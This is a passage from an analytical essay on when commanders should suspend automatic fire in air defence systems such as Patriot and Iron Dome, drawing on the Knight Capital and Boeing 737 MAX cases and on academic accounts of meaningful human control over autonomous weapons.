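
Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who led Israel's air defences, denied any human error or malfunction. The air force had made the system more sensitive because it expected unrest on the border. "We had five seconds to decide," he said, and he praised the battery commander's decision to intercept. A person therefore seems to have approved at least some of the launches, so requiring human approval instead of automatic fire might have changed nothing.

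There is no sign that Hamas meant to trigger the system, but Business Insider pointed out that using cheap gunfire to provoke expensive launches would be an extremely efficient strategy. Ynet News' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) describes an earlier launch, set off by gunfire in Gaza in November 2015 after an upgrade had made the system highly sensitive. If Israel had responded to such errors by suspending automatic fire, Hamas could have used cheap gunfire to pause the defence and then fired real rockets.

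The break-even calculation assumes that the number of missiles does not depend on the suspension, but an enemy who learns of the suspension may save missiles for it. In the example, a commander who normally expects 0.1 missiles would suspend automatic fire, since 0.1 is below the break-even number of 0.21. If the enemy then fires ten, the suspension loses 60 lives on average and saves 1.26. The commander should therefore base the decision on the number of missiles to expect if the enemy learns of the suspension.

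A defender can make a suspension harder to exploit by keeping it secret. An enemy will often hear about the error itself, as people in southern Israel posted videos of the Iron Dome launches within hours, but nobody can film the mode a weapon is in. Varying how long suspensions last also helps, and so does a good fallback, because an enemy gains little by causing a defence to switch from automatic fire to fast, well-practised human approval.

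The danger that an enemy will provoke errors is also a reason against always leaving automatic fire on. If the enemy can choose when a battery fires, the battery may use up its interceptors on decoys or shoot down its own side's aircraft. The best response is to suspend automatic fire only against the type of target the enemy is imitating. An error that wastes interceptors but endangers nobody is a weak reason to suspend automatic fire completely.

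### Attacks on people and vehicles

Waiting usually does less harm when a weapon attacks people or vehicles than when it defends against missiles. An incoming missile can hit before anyone decides whether to fire, but a drone crew that is unsure about a truck can often wait and attack it the next day. A mistaken attack on the ground may also kill more people than a mistaken shot at a fighter jet, for instance if the crew mistakes a bus for a truck.

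Some targets must be attacked quickly. A mobile missile launcher may fire and hide within minutes, and tanks may be about to overrun an infantry position. A person who sees such a target on a video feed can still approve an attack while automatic fire is suspended. The defender loses only the targets that the machine would have attacked before anyone could look at them.

Jamming makes the loss larger, because suspending automatic fire in effect grounds any drones that operators can't reach by radio. An army that depends on those drones to hold its front line could then face a choice much like a Patriot commander's.

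### Narrower measures

A commander can often remove most of the danger to friendly aircraft without suspending all automatic fire, for example by excluding a single class of target, as the Army did with anti-radiation missiles in 2003. The defender loses little if the enemy has few weapons of that class or if other defences can deal with them. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the Gulf states generally keep Patriot for missiles and use helicopters, aircraft and short-range weapons against drones. They would lose little by barring Patriot from firing automatically at drones. The measure fails if the software misidentifies the next friendly jet as a class of target that has not been excluded.

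Another way is to raise the classification threshold, so that the software needs stronger evidence before it classifies a track as a missile. Israel did the opposite before the Iron Dome launches. Haimovich said that the air force tries to balance sensitivity against false alarms, and that "the tension is constant", because a less sensitive system will miss some real rockets.

Suppose that a higher threshold halves the wrong shots in the example, from 0.73 to about 0.37, but makes the system ignore four more real missiles in every 100. The change saves about 0.73 lives but loses 0.04 × 20, or 0.8, for each missile the enemy fires. Full suspension then saves the most lives if the commander expects fewer than about 0.1 missiles. Between 0.1 and 0.9, raising the threshold saves the most, and above 0.9, changing nothing does. A higher threshold would not prevent a wrong shot at a track that fits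 the software's criteria perfectly, as the Tornado's did. To prevent that, someone has to change the criteria.

Closing the airspace protects friendly aircraft without weakening the defence. If nine in ten of them stay away, the expected number of wrong shots in the example falls from 0.73 to 0.07, lower than with human approval. Most aircraft had left Al Udeid days before the attack in June 2025, and most of the people had moved off the base. Suspending automatic fire that evening would have protected few friendly pilots, and a missile that got through was unlikely to kill many people.

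Governments are often reluctant to close airspace because doing so strands passengers and costs airlines money. Iran left its airspace open on the night its air defences shot down flight 752, although it had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation. Armed forces cannot always ground their own aircraft either. The Gulf states needed their helicopters and jets to shoot down drones.

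If aircraft have to fly, commanders can route them around the batteries, which planners failed to do for the Tornado. A detour uses extra fuel, which a damaged aircraft may not have, and an enemy who discovers a regular corridor can send drones along it. Many batteries also defend the airfields where the aircraft have to land.

For those batteries, a commander can limit the approval requirement to the approach path and to the times when aircraft are landing. If four jets land within ten minutes during a ten-hour night, a single missile that is equally likely to arrive at any time that night has a one in 60 chance of arriving while automatic fire is off. The chance is much higher if the enemy can see the jets coming in and times the launch to match.

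## Who orders a suspension and what should end it

The fifth premise of the argument for suspension is that the pause yields information that improves the next decision. Whether it does depends largely on what people do during the pause. If a battery spends a week under human approval and then returns to automatic fire with the same software, settings and crew, the pause has protected friendly aircraft for that week, but nobody has learned anything from it.

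A commander can learn a lot from even a quick check. In the invented example, one wrong shot raised the chance of a fault from 5% to 33%. Suppose technicians spend the night running recorded flights like the fatal one through the software, a test that would expose a real fault nine times in ten and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a fault falls back to about 5%, and the commander can restore automatic fire with about as much confidence as the day before the error.

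Such a check needs records, and the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 had none. A suspended battery can also collect new evidence, because it still tracks and classifies objects and its crew can log what it would have fired at. Every friendly flight then tests the software without endangering anyone. But the log may make the weapon look safer than it is, because pilots who have just lost a colleague may keep well clear of the batteries.

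### Choosing the trigger

The strictest rule suspends automatic fire after any wrong shot. In the example, a sound battery fires on one friendly track in 1,000. If each battery sees 100 friendly tracks a day, this rule suspends a sound battery about every ten days, so a force of ten has about one suspension a day. It suspends a faulty battery, which fires on one friendly track in 50, within about half a day.

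A commander could instead suspend automatic fire only after a second error within the next 200 friendly tracks. This would avoid suspending a sound battery about 82% of the time and still suspend a faulty one 98% of the time, but the second error would kill another crew.

Near misses can give the same information before anyone dies. Suppose there are ten near misses for every wrong shot, and the rule is to suspend automatic fire after two near misses in 20 friendly tracks. A faulty battery would meet that condition 93% of the time and a sound one less than 2% of the time. The faulty battery has about a one in three chance of firing wrongly during those 20 tracks, so the suspension would often come before a wrong shot. The rule works only if crews report near misses, and they will report fewer if each report brings an inquiry. Before the 2003 invasion, an officer in Kuwait was writing daily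 reports of false missile tracks, but no rule required anyone to act on them.

Stock markets suspend trading at preset thresholds, so nobody has to know the cause of a fall or persuade a superior. Under the American rules adopted after the crash of May 2010, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops all trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. A comparable rule for a battery might end automatic fire after a certain number of launches in ten minutes, but a mass missile attack would trigger it just when the defence most needed speed.

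Market halts end after a set time, which suits a panic because traders mostly need time to think, but waiting 15 minutes does not fix a software fault.

### Stopping before diagnosing

The trading firm Knight Capital had no such cut-off for its own software. According to the US market regulator's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On 1 August 2012, that server ran an old, defective program that kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight made more than four million trades in 45 minutes from 212 small customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

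Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, technicians looked for the cause while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old program too. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

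A weapon crew needs the same guidance, because trying to diagnose a fault while automatic fire is on may allow more wrong shots or introduce a new fault. Knight would have risked little by disconnecting, but a battery that stops firing may let a missile through. For a battery, the equivalent of disconnecting is therefore usually a switch to human approval.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, the firm responded to such events by changing only what would prevent the exact problem from recurring. The Army's first response to the Tornado shootdown had the same weakness, because it required approval only for shots at supposed anti-radiation missiles.

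### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator or commander can also decide whether to order a suspension without a preset trigger. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this after a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond, and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

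In December FAA staff estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly if MCAS misfired. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

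The risk looks smaller over the seven months to July 2019, by which time the FAA expected a fix. If 15 crashes are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, the chance of one among some 350 aircraft in those months is only about 2%. The aircraft's record suggested a much higher risk. There had been one crash in its first 17 months of service, when the fleet never exceeded 250, and at that rate the chance of another by July was over 40%. A rate based on one crash is unreliable, and the directive had since warned pilots. But the 2% depended on an assumption about how many pilots would react correctly. If ten in 100 had failed to do so, the same calculation would give nearly 20%.

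FAA guidance allowed pilots four seconds to recognise and react to this kind of failure, but one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The FAA was relying on pilots to catch a machine's error within seconds, just as a commander who leaves automatic fire on relies on operators to veto wrong shots. An independent review later faulted the FAA's risk assessment method for using subjective judgements in place of data, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

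Aerospace America reports that the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, told Congress the agency had thought the emergency directive was sufficient. In February 2019 FAA officials described the crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

Many other countries grounded the aircraft within two days and required evidence before letting it fly again, but the FAA waited until 13 March, when it had satellite data and wreckage linking the two crashes. A government inspector's review later examined the delay. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* describes engineers' warning of a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, which officials set aside because it lacked detailed flight data and managerial review. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*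 reports that the review concluded the FAA was waiting for better data and had not overridden its staff.

The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months. FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) lifted the general ban but required corrective work on each existing aircraft before it flew again, along with maintenance and new pilot training. FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) lists new software for the flight controls and displays, and revised procedures in the flight manual. A military command could likewise lift a suspension one battery at a time, as each receives its correction and its crew completes the training.

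The pause also revealed faults unrelated to the crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure lists wiring bundles too close together in about 12 places and a software problem, separate from MCAS, that could also have moved the tail surface that controls pitch. Boeing found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft it inspected. This is good evidence for the fifth premise, though the inspectors had many months and access to every part of the aircraft.

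The comparison with weapons fails in several ways. A parked airliner endangers nobody, its passengers can take another aircraft, and no enemy could exploit the grounding. A crash is also obvious, whereas a battery crew may not know that it has shot down a friendly aircraft. A defender at war would rarely have 20 months for repairs. Commanders can more easily copy what the FAA did in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland. The agency grounded that model within hours, and within weeks it approved an inspection that each of the 171 aircraft had to pass before flying again, according to an FAA announcement.

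### Who stops and who restarts

Everyone who might order a suspension has some reason to order it too readily or too late.

| Authority | Time to act | Interest that may distort the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds | Fears blame for stopping the weapon, and may be sitting at the missile's target |
| Unit commander | Minutes | Wants the unit to look competent and stay in the fight |
| Theatre command | Minutes to hours | May have chosen the settings that led to the error |
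| Outside safety body | Days or longer | Takes the blame for clearing a faulty weapon, but not for a missile that gets through |

Only the operator and the unit commander can act before a quick second shot, so they need the power to switch the weapon to human approval without asking anyone. Theatre command can see whether other batteries have had the same trouble and where friendly aircraft are flying, so it is better placed to widen or narrow the suspension. A safety body is too slow to stop a weapon, but it can judge whether a repair works.

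Restarting automatic fire should require someone more senior than stopping it does, and someone who did not make the original mistake. One workable rule would let a battery suspend automatic fire for an hour on its own authority. The regional commander could extend the suspension or end it early, but would have to record a reason. After a confirmed wrong shot, theatre command would restore full automatic fire only after a safety body had reported on the repair. If a mass attack came before that report, theatre command could restore automatic fire against ballistic missiles alone and would answer for that decision later.

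The maker of a weapon should not run the tests that clear it. According to a Senate Commerce Committee report, during testing of the repaired 737 MAX, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator trials of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An assumption about that reaction time had made the first risk estimate look tolerable.

Rivalry between services can distort the decision too. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force took control of the Army's shots. It had good reason to act because its pilots were at risk, but it gained more from the restriction than the Army did. Its air bases also needed protection from missiles, which gave it some reason to keep the restriction moderate.

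### What clean tests can prove

Before restoring automatic fire, a commander would ideally know that investigators had found the cause of the error, engineers had fixed it, crews had retrained, and testers had tried the repaired weapon with those crews. But investigators may never find the cause, and accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown still disagree about what caused it. If the cause stays uncertain, the case for restoring automatic fire rests mainly on testing.

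If a weapon fires wrongly on a fraction p of friendly tracks, the chance that it makes no error in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible. For small p, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A hundred clean trials therefore leave a rate of 3 in 100 plausible. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if one of them produces an error.

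A weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would still have about a one-in-four chance of making an error in 3,000 trials and failing this test.

The trials also have to be independent and realistic. If testers run 100 simulated flights 30 times each through software that gives the same answer every time it sees the same flight, they have 100 trials, not 3,000. Live missile tests are far too few. Patriot had five in fiscal 2013, according to DOT&E. They mainly showed that it could hit real targets, which is little evidence of whether it holds fire on friendly aircraft. Most of the trials would have to come from recorded flights, simulation, and logs from batteries with automatic fire switched off.

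Ruling out a serious fault takes much less testing. About 150 clean trials are enough to show that the error rate is below 1 in 50, the faulty system's rate in the example. They would also cut the chance of a fault from 33% to under 3%, provided the trials resembled the conditions of the error. A commander during a war could reasonably restart automatic fire on that evidence and continue testing. Demanding 3,000 clean trials of the software and none of the crew who replace it would be unfair, since human approval has an error rate too.

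### Patriot's repairs and retests

The Army did much of what a commander would want before lifting a restriction. Some Patriot units had kept launchers on standby as standard practice. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the control that replaced this practice, called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. In 2003 readying a launcher had amounted to an order to fire, which was no longer true under Weapon Safe.

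The Army also developed new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to address many of the faults of 2003, and tested it with soldiers in 2006. For that test it added a larger coordination centre to the battalion command post, because it believed two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. Hawley, whose team evaluated the soldiers' performance, reports that friendly-fire shots were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, as were conditions that could lead to them, including lost tracks and broken network connections.

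The soldiers had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and the testers rewrote parts of the test script to work around this. Hawley calls this a "hollow test", one that meets the requirement to test but reveals little about the system. His team came under heavy pressure to support the software's release on the promise that it would be fixed later. The request for release mostly did not address the problems with training and human performance.

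The Army's rules made those problems easy to ignore. When a test exposed faulty equipment, the programme's managers had to produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator tracked their progress. The evaluator could also report poor training to the commands responsible, but had no authority to make them act. A rule for ending a suspension would need to give the evaluator that authority, or crews could return to automatic fire with new software but without better training.

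Hawley's team then worked with the Army's air defence school on a trial of more demanding training. The trial went well, and units could buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought mattered most.

Hawley had argued for these changes himself, so an outside check is useful. DOT&E found in 2013 that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, as it had found in the two previous rounds of software tests. Many of the test unit's experienced operators had moved to deploying units before the test. The newest software also did worse than its predecessor against some threats, which is a reason to retest the whole system after a repair, not just the part that failed. The office recommended launching targets at unannounced times and using test crews with a realistic mix of skill. Both would make it harder for a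 well-rehearsed crew to pass a test that an ordinary crew would fail.

We can't infer from this how often Patriot would fire on a friendly aircraft in combat, because the public reports give no error counts and testers deliberately create difficult situations. But when Hawley wrote in January 2017, incidents like those of 2003 were still occurring in tests of new software, and the Air Force still had to authorize every Patriot shot. That restriction had lasted almost 14 years without forcing the Army to remove the causes of the incidents.

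## What meaningful human control requires

An Air Force controller who must authorise every Patriot shot can prevent any of them, but may know no more about the target than the battery's crew does. People who call for "meaningful human control" want more than the power to prevent a shot, but they disagree about how much more and whether a person must exercise control at the moment of firing.

### A phrase from a campaign

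In March 2013 a British minister told parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's doctrine was less definite. It described letting a drone fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step". Under the doctrine, this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of the law of war.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out the conflict and called on Britain to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36 is a British campaign group that takes its name from the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. It set three requirements:

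- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason the system suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there.
- **Action.** A person starts the attack by a positive action.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The group accepted that one attack can include several targets, but it thought control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out a series of attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. It also held that setting a weapon's parameters is not enough, because someone would do that for even the most autonomous weapon. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a copy of a debate held two months later, records another minister offering the reassurance that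 a person is always involved in "setting the parameters" of a defensive system's automatic mode.

The phrase spread quickly, partly because it was vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit its "constructive ambiguity", which let governments with very different views discuss it. Many people who used it dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* warned that this left it unclear whether people had to control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. For example, a Patriot battery commander who can switch automatic fire on and off controls the system, even if nobody could have stopped a particular shot.

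### Four accounts of the standard

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armed forces already used without much controversy. A group of academics had proposed in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that nobody who fired a catapult had either. A standard that almost no weapon in history has met, they argued, cannot identify what is new about autonomy. They proposed three components instead:

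1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

They also describe a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. This person fires every shot but controls nothing that matters. By contrast, they consider the supervised defensive systems that at least 30 countries had to be under human control, even though nobody approves each shot. People set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the systems, and watch so that they can turn them off. Much of the control therefore lies in the decision to switch the weapon on.

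In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two necessary conditions, basing their account on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their own actions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects.

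Their example of failed tracking is image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles failed in the same way, because a landing Tornado also matched the flight pattern they specified.

The tracing condition fits Patriot's history even better. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because it requires the same person to understand the weapon and accept responsibility for it. Before 2003, people who ran Patriot's operational tests knew that it could misclassify aircraft, while the crews who would have to answer for its shots had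 learned to trust it.

Both of these accounts apply one test to every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer a sliding standard, with five levels of control:

| Level | Who selects the target and starts the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person does both |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| 3 | Software selects the target and a person must approve it |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto |
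| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions, depending on what the weapon attacks, where, and how it works. Level 3 could be allowed for attacks on people or occupied vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas, and for attacks on targets chosen in advance, where the operator only confirms that nothing has changed. Level 4 might be acceptable only for defence against objects with nobody inside, such as incoming missiles and shells. Level 5 is ruled out unless the area and time are so narrow that a person is in effect choosing the target.

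Asking for less control is sensible when nobody is inside the target and there is little time, but the right level then depends on what the target is, and in air defence software often classifies the target. Lieutenant White's F/A-18 was an occupied aircraft, which under this standard needed at least approval, but Patriot classified it as a missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly guard against this by also requiring a well-structured setting for level 4, and they list friendly forces among the relevant features of a setting. Iraq in 2003 would have been hard to describe as well structured, because friendly sorties vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

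In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed treaty rules instead of a definition of meaningful human control. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants people to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

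The proposal has changed little since then, but the organisation has explained more fully what the user of such a weapon must do. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds that commanders must ensure, before activating a weapon, that every strike it could make will be lawful. This duty applies across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, regardless of what triggers a strike, and it includes accounting for reasonably foreseeable changes after activation. A commander can do this for a gun that fires only at fast objects coming in over open sea, but not for a loitering munition near a town, which could make too many different strikes for anyone to check.

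### Whether the reasons support the standard

Advocates of the standard often give three reasons for it: obeying the law of war, keeping someone responsible for wrongful deaths, and respecting human dignity. These goals don't all require the same kind of control.

The legal duties fall on people. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), commanders and combatants must determine whether their attacks are lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment. This duty leaves open how much of the work a machine may do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that robots might one day obey the law better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a weapon with a better average record may still make mistakes that any soldier would avoid. They cite image software that testers tricked into mistaking school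 buses for ostriches.

This is a good reason to add a person only if that person can catch such mistakes. The experiments on hurried approvers suggest that many people would accept a wrong label if they had only a few seconds and no other information. People also make their own mistakes, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they misread correct data. The legal argument therefore supports human control only where the human check reduces unlawful harm, and testing is needed to find out how often it does.

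The argument from responsibility goes back to a 2007 article by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. He argued that if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, nobody could fairly be blamed, because the programmers may have warned of the weapon's limits, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He thought that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so using such weapons would be wrong. Philosophers call a case like this a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation "in which no moral agent is responsible".

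Susanne Burri, another philosopher, replies that there is no gap if commanders use the weapon only where it can reliably identify legitimate targets. A commander who uses it elsewhere is to blame for the results. Johannes Himmelreich defines a commander's control more precisely. Commanders control an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not happen without that order. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who discuss both replies, add that commanders must have good reason to believe that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind.

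The loss of White's F/A-18 shows why they are right to add this. The tactical director's order to ready the launchers meets Himmelreich's definition of control, because it made the system fire and withholding it would have prevented the shot. But according to the fuller account of that night, the director had this control without knowing it, so this control is a poor basis for blame.

Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot shootdowns as a real example of an accountability gap, and Central Command disciplined nobody. But the Army's board of inquiry had recommended reprimanding the tactical director, which is close to the opposite problem, one the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for failures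 they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where instruments misled the operators.

Putting a person next to the weapon can make responsibility look settled when it isn't. Investigators can name an operator who had two seconds to veto a shot, even though the operator had no real chance to prevent it. The responsibility argument supports giving someone enough time, knowledge and authority to be fairly blamed. That person may be the commander who switched on automatic fire or the official who approved the software.

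Even when a person approves the shot, an honest mistake may leave nobody criminally responsible, because a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. A person authorised the shot at Iran Air Flight 655, and the United States later compensated the victims' families but prosecuted nobody. Some writers propose that states should likewise pay for all civilian harm by autonomous weapons, regardless of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation cannot replace punishment, which condemns the act and the person who committed it. Their objection holds for crimes, but most of the wrong shots in air defence have been accidents.

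Dignity would be a reason for human control even if machines never made mistakes. Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, thinks that even in war people must acknowledge the personhood of those they kill. When an autonomous weapon attacks, "there is no one who decides" whether the target should live or die, and he finds this deeply disrespectful. Burri answers that a robot following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. This reply fails because Sparrow's complaint is about the people who sent the robot.

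A better objection is that gunners who shell a position beyond the horizon don't consider each enemy soldier either. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the gunners' commander at least judged that the people in that place, at that time, should be attacked. When a weapon searches for hours, perhaps nobody has made even that judgement. So the dignity argument has some force against weapons that search for people to attack, and the ICRC cites ethical concerns as one reason to prohibit them.

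The dignity argument applies much less to missile defence, because the intended target is a missile and not a person. If the software mislabels an aircraft, human approval doesn't mean that anyone decided to kill the crew. The lieutenant approved the shot at the Tornado, but she believed she was destroying a missile, so nobody decided that the aircraft's two crew members should die.

### Critics of the standard

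Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, called meaningful human control ill-defined and "possibly a red herring" in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act, and people under time pressure tend to overlook evidence. One investigation of the 1994 helicopter shootdown over Iraq counted 130 human errors. Cummings doubts that putting people in such situations gives them meaningful control.

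She would require "meaningful human certification" instead. People would certify in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. After rigorous testing, they would also certify that the weapon identifies such targets and responds to unexpected events better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use any weapon that passed. Makers would lose their legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents, which would give them a reason to take the tests seriously. When she wrote, she thought only weapons aimed at fixed, well-mapped targets, such as the Tomahawk cruise missile, could pass.

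Certification fills a gap in the other accounts, which barely cover how often a weapon may be wrong. But when people and software can work together, the software alone should be compared with the two combined rather than with people alone. Suppose that crews alone would fire on one friendly aircraft in 500 and the software alone on one in 1,000. The software would pass a test of whether it does better than people, but if a person with time to check would catch half of its errors, the two together would fire on only one in 2,000. The person might also stop the software from firing at some real missiles, so the combination needs testing as well.

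A certificate is also reliable only for the conditions tested. A Patriot crew could not have learned from any prewar test that a particular Tornado's transponder had failed that night. The US Army had fielded Patriot without fully correcting faults found in its own tests, so certification needs someone with the authority to refuse it.

Wood (2026), a philosopher, defends weapons that nobody supervises after launch, arguing that people can control them beforehand by choosing the sensors, munitions, place, time and rules for selecting targets. If an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, a commander can keep it away from building sites and farms, or use it at night when the bulldozers are parked. Wood calls this kind of weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what its user decided. He thinks that demanding direct control over each attack is a "ban in disguise"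 and would also rule out missile defences that few people object to.

He worries more about software that recommends targets. If officers defer to it, he writes, they become "meat-robots pressing buttons". Such a system is "will-offloading", because people have handed it their judgement even though they approve every strike. An unsupervised weapon may therefore be under better control than one that needs approval. The reports about Gaza, if true, would be an example of such deference.

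Wood also rejects the tracking condition. A thermostat does not respond to its owner's moral reasons, such as a visitor's illness, but the owner still controls it. Wood even says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it negligently. By that standard, almost anyone who understands a weapon and chooses to use it would have meaningful control, so the word "meaningful" adds very little.

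His main argument is still strong for short missions in places the user knows well, but it depends on users understanding the weapon's limits, which is a lot to ask. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, says that before using an autonomous weapon a general would have to assess, among other things, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether staff could switch it off at once. Armed forces have not always been satisfied with limits set beforehand. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that an early version of Britain's Brimstone missile, which searched for targets by itself within a set area, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

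### Four cases

Suppose a battery defends a base against missiles. Airliners keep away, but friendly jets sometimes cross the area, and the software may mislabel one as a missile. Human control differs across four versions of this case. In the first, an operator has 20 seconds to approve each shot. In the second, an operator has two seconds to veto each shot, and in the third, several minutes. In the fourth, nobody can stop a shot in time, but a commander can suspend automatic fire after an error.

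The table shows whether each account would probably count the shot as under control. These are inferences, since the accounts do not discuss exactly these cases.

| Account | 20 seconds to approve | Two-second veto | Ample time to veto | Suspension after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes, if the operator is well informed | No | Perhaps, within one short attack | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, if the operator is well informed | Only through the decision to switch on | Yes | Only through the decision to switch on |
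| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Only if the operator can tell a jet from a missile | Only if the software can | Yes, if the operator understands the system | Only if the software can tell a jet from a missile |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Yes | No | Yes, if few jets cross | No |
| ICRC | Outside its definition of an autonomous weapon | No | Yes, within its other limits | No |
| Wood | No, if the operator defers to the software | Yes, if the limits set beforehand are tight | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

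Cummings would ask for the test results in all four cases. She would accept a two-second veto if tests had shown that the weapon was better than people at telling jets from missiles.

The accounts disagree about the 20-second approver because time is only part of what that person needs. Bertuccelli estimates that 20 seconds is enough for a quick check of a Patriot track. An operator who can see the track's speed and call a neighbouring radar in that time would meet the requirements of most of the accounts. But if the screen shows only the word "missile", the operator is close to the person with the light bulb, and another minute with the same screen would not help.

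The two-second veto counts for little under any of the accounts. Under some, the weapon might be acceptable because of its software, its testing or the commander's earlier decisions, but it would be equally acceptable without the veto. A force that describes such a weapon as "human-supervised" should therefore have to justify it as if it had no supervisor.

Nearly everyone accepts supervision as meaningful control if the supervisor has ample time to intervene and uses it. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that automation bias is worse when a person's only role is to override decisions the machine has already made. Even with five minutes to intervene, an operator who has no reason to doubt the software may not look at the track.

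### What the power to suspend adds

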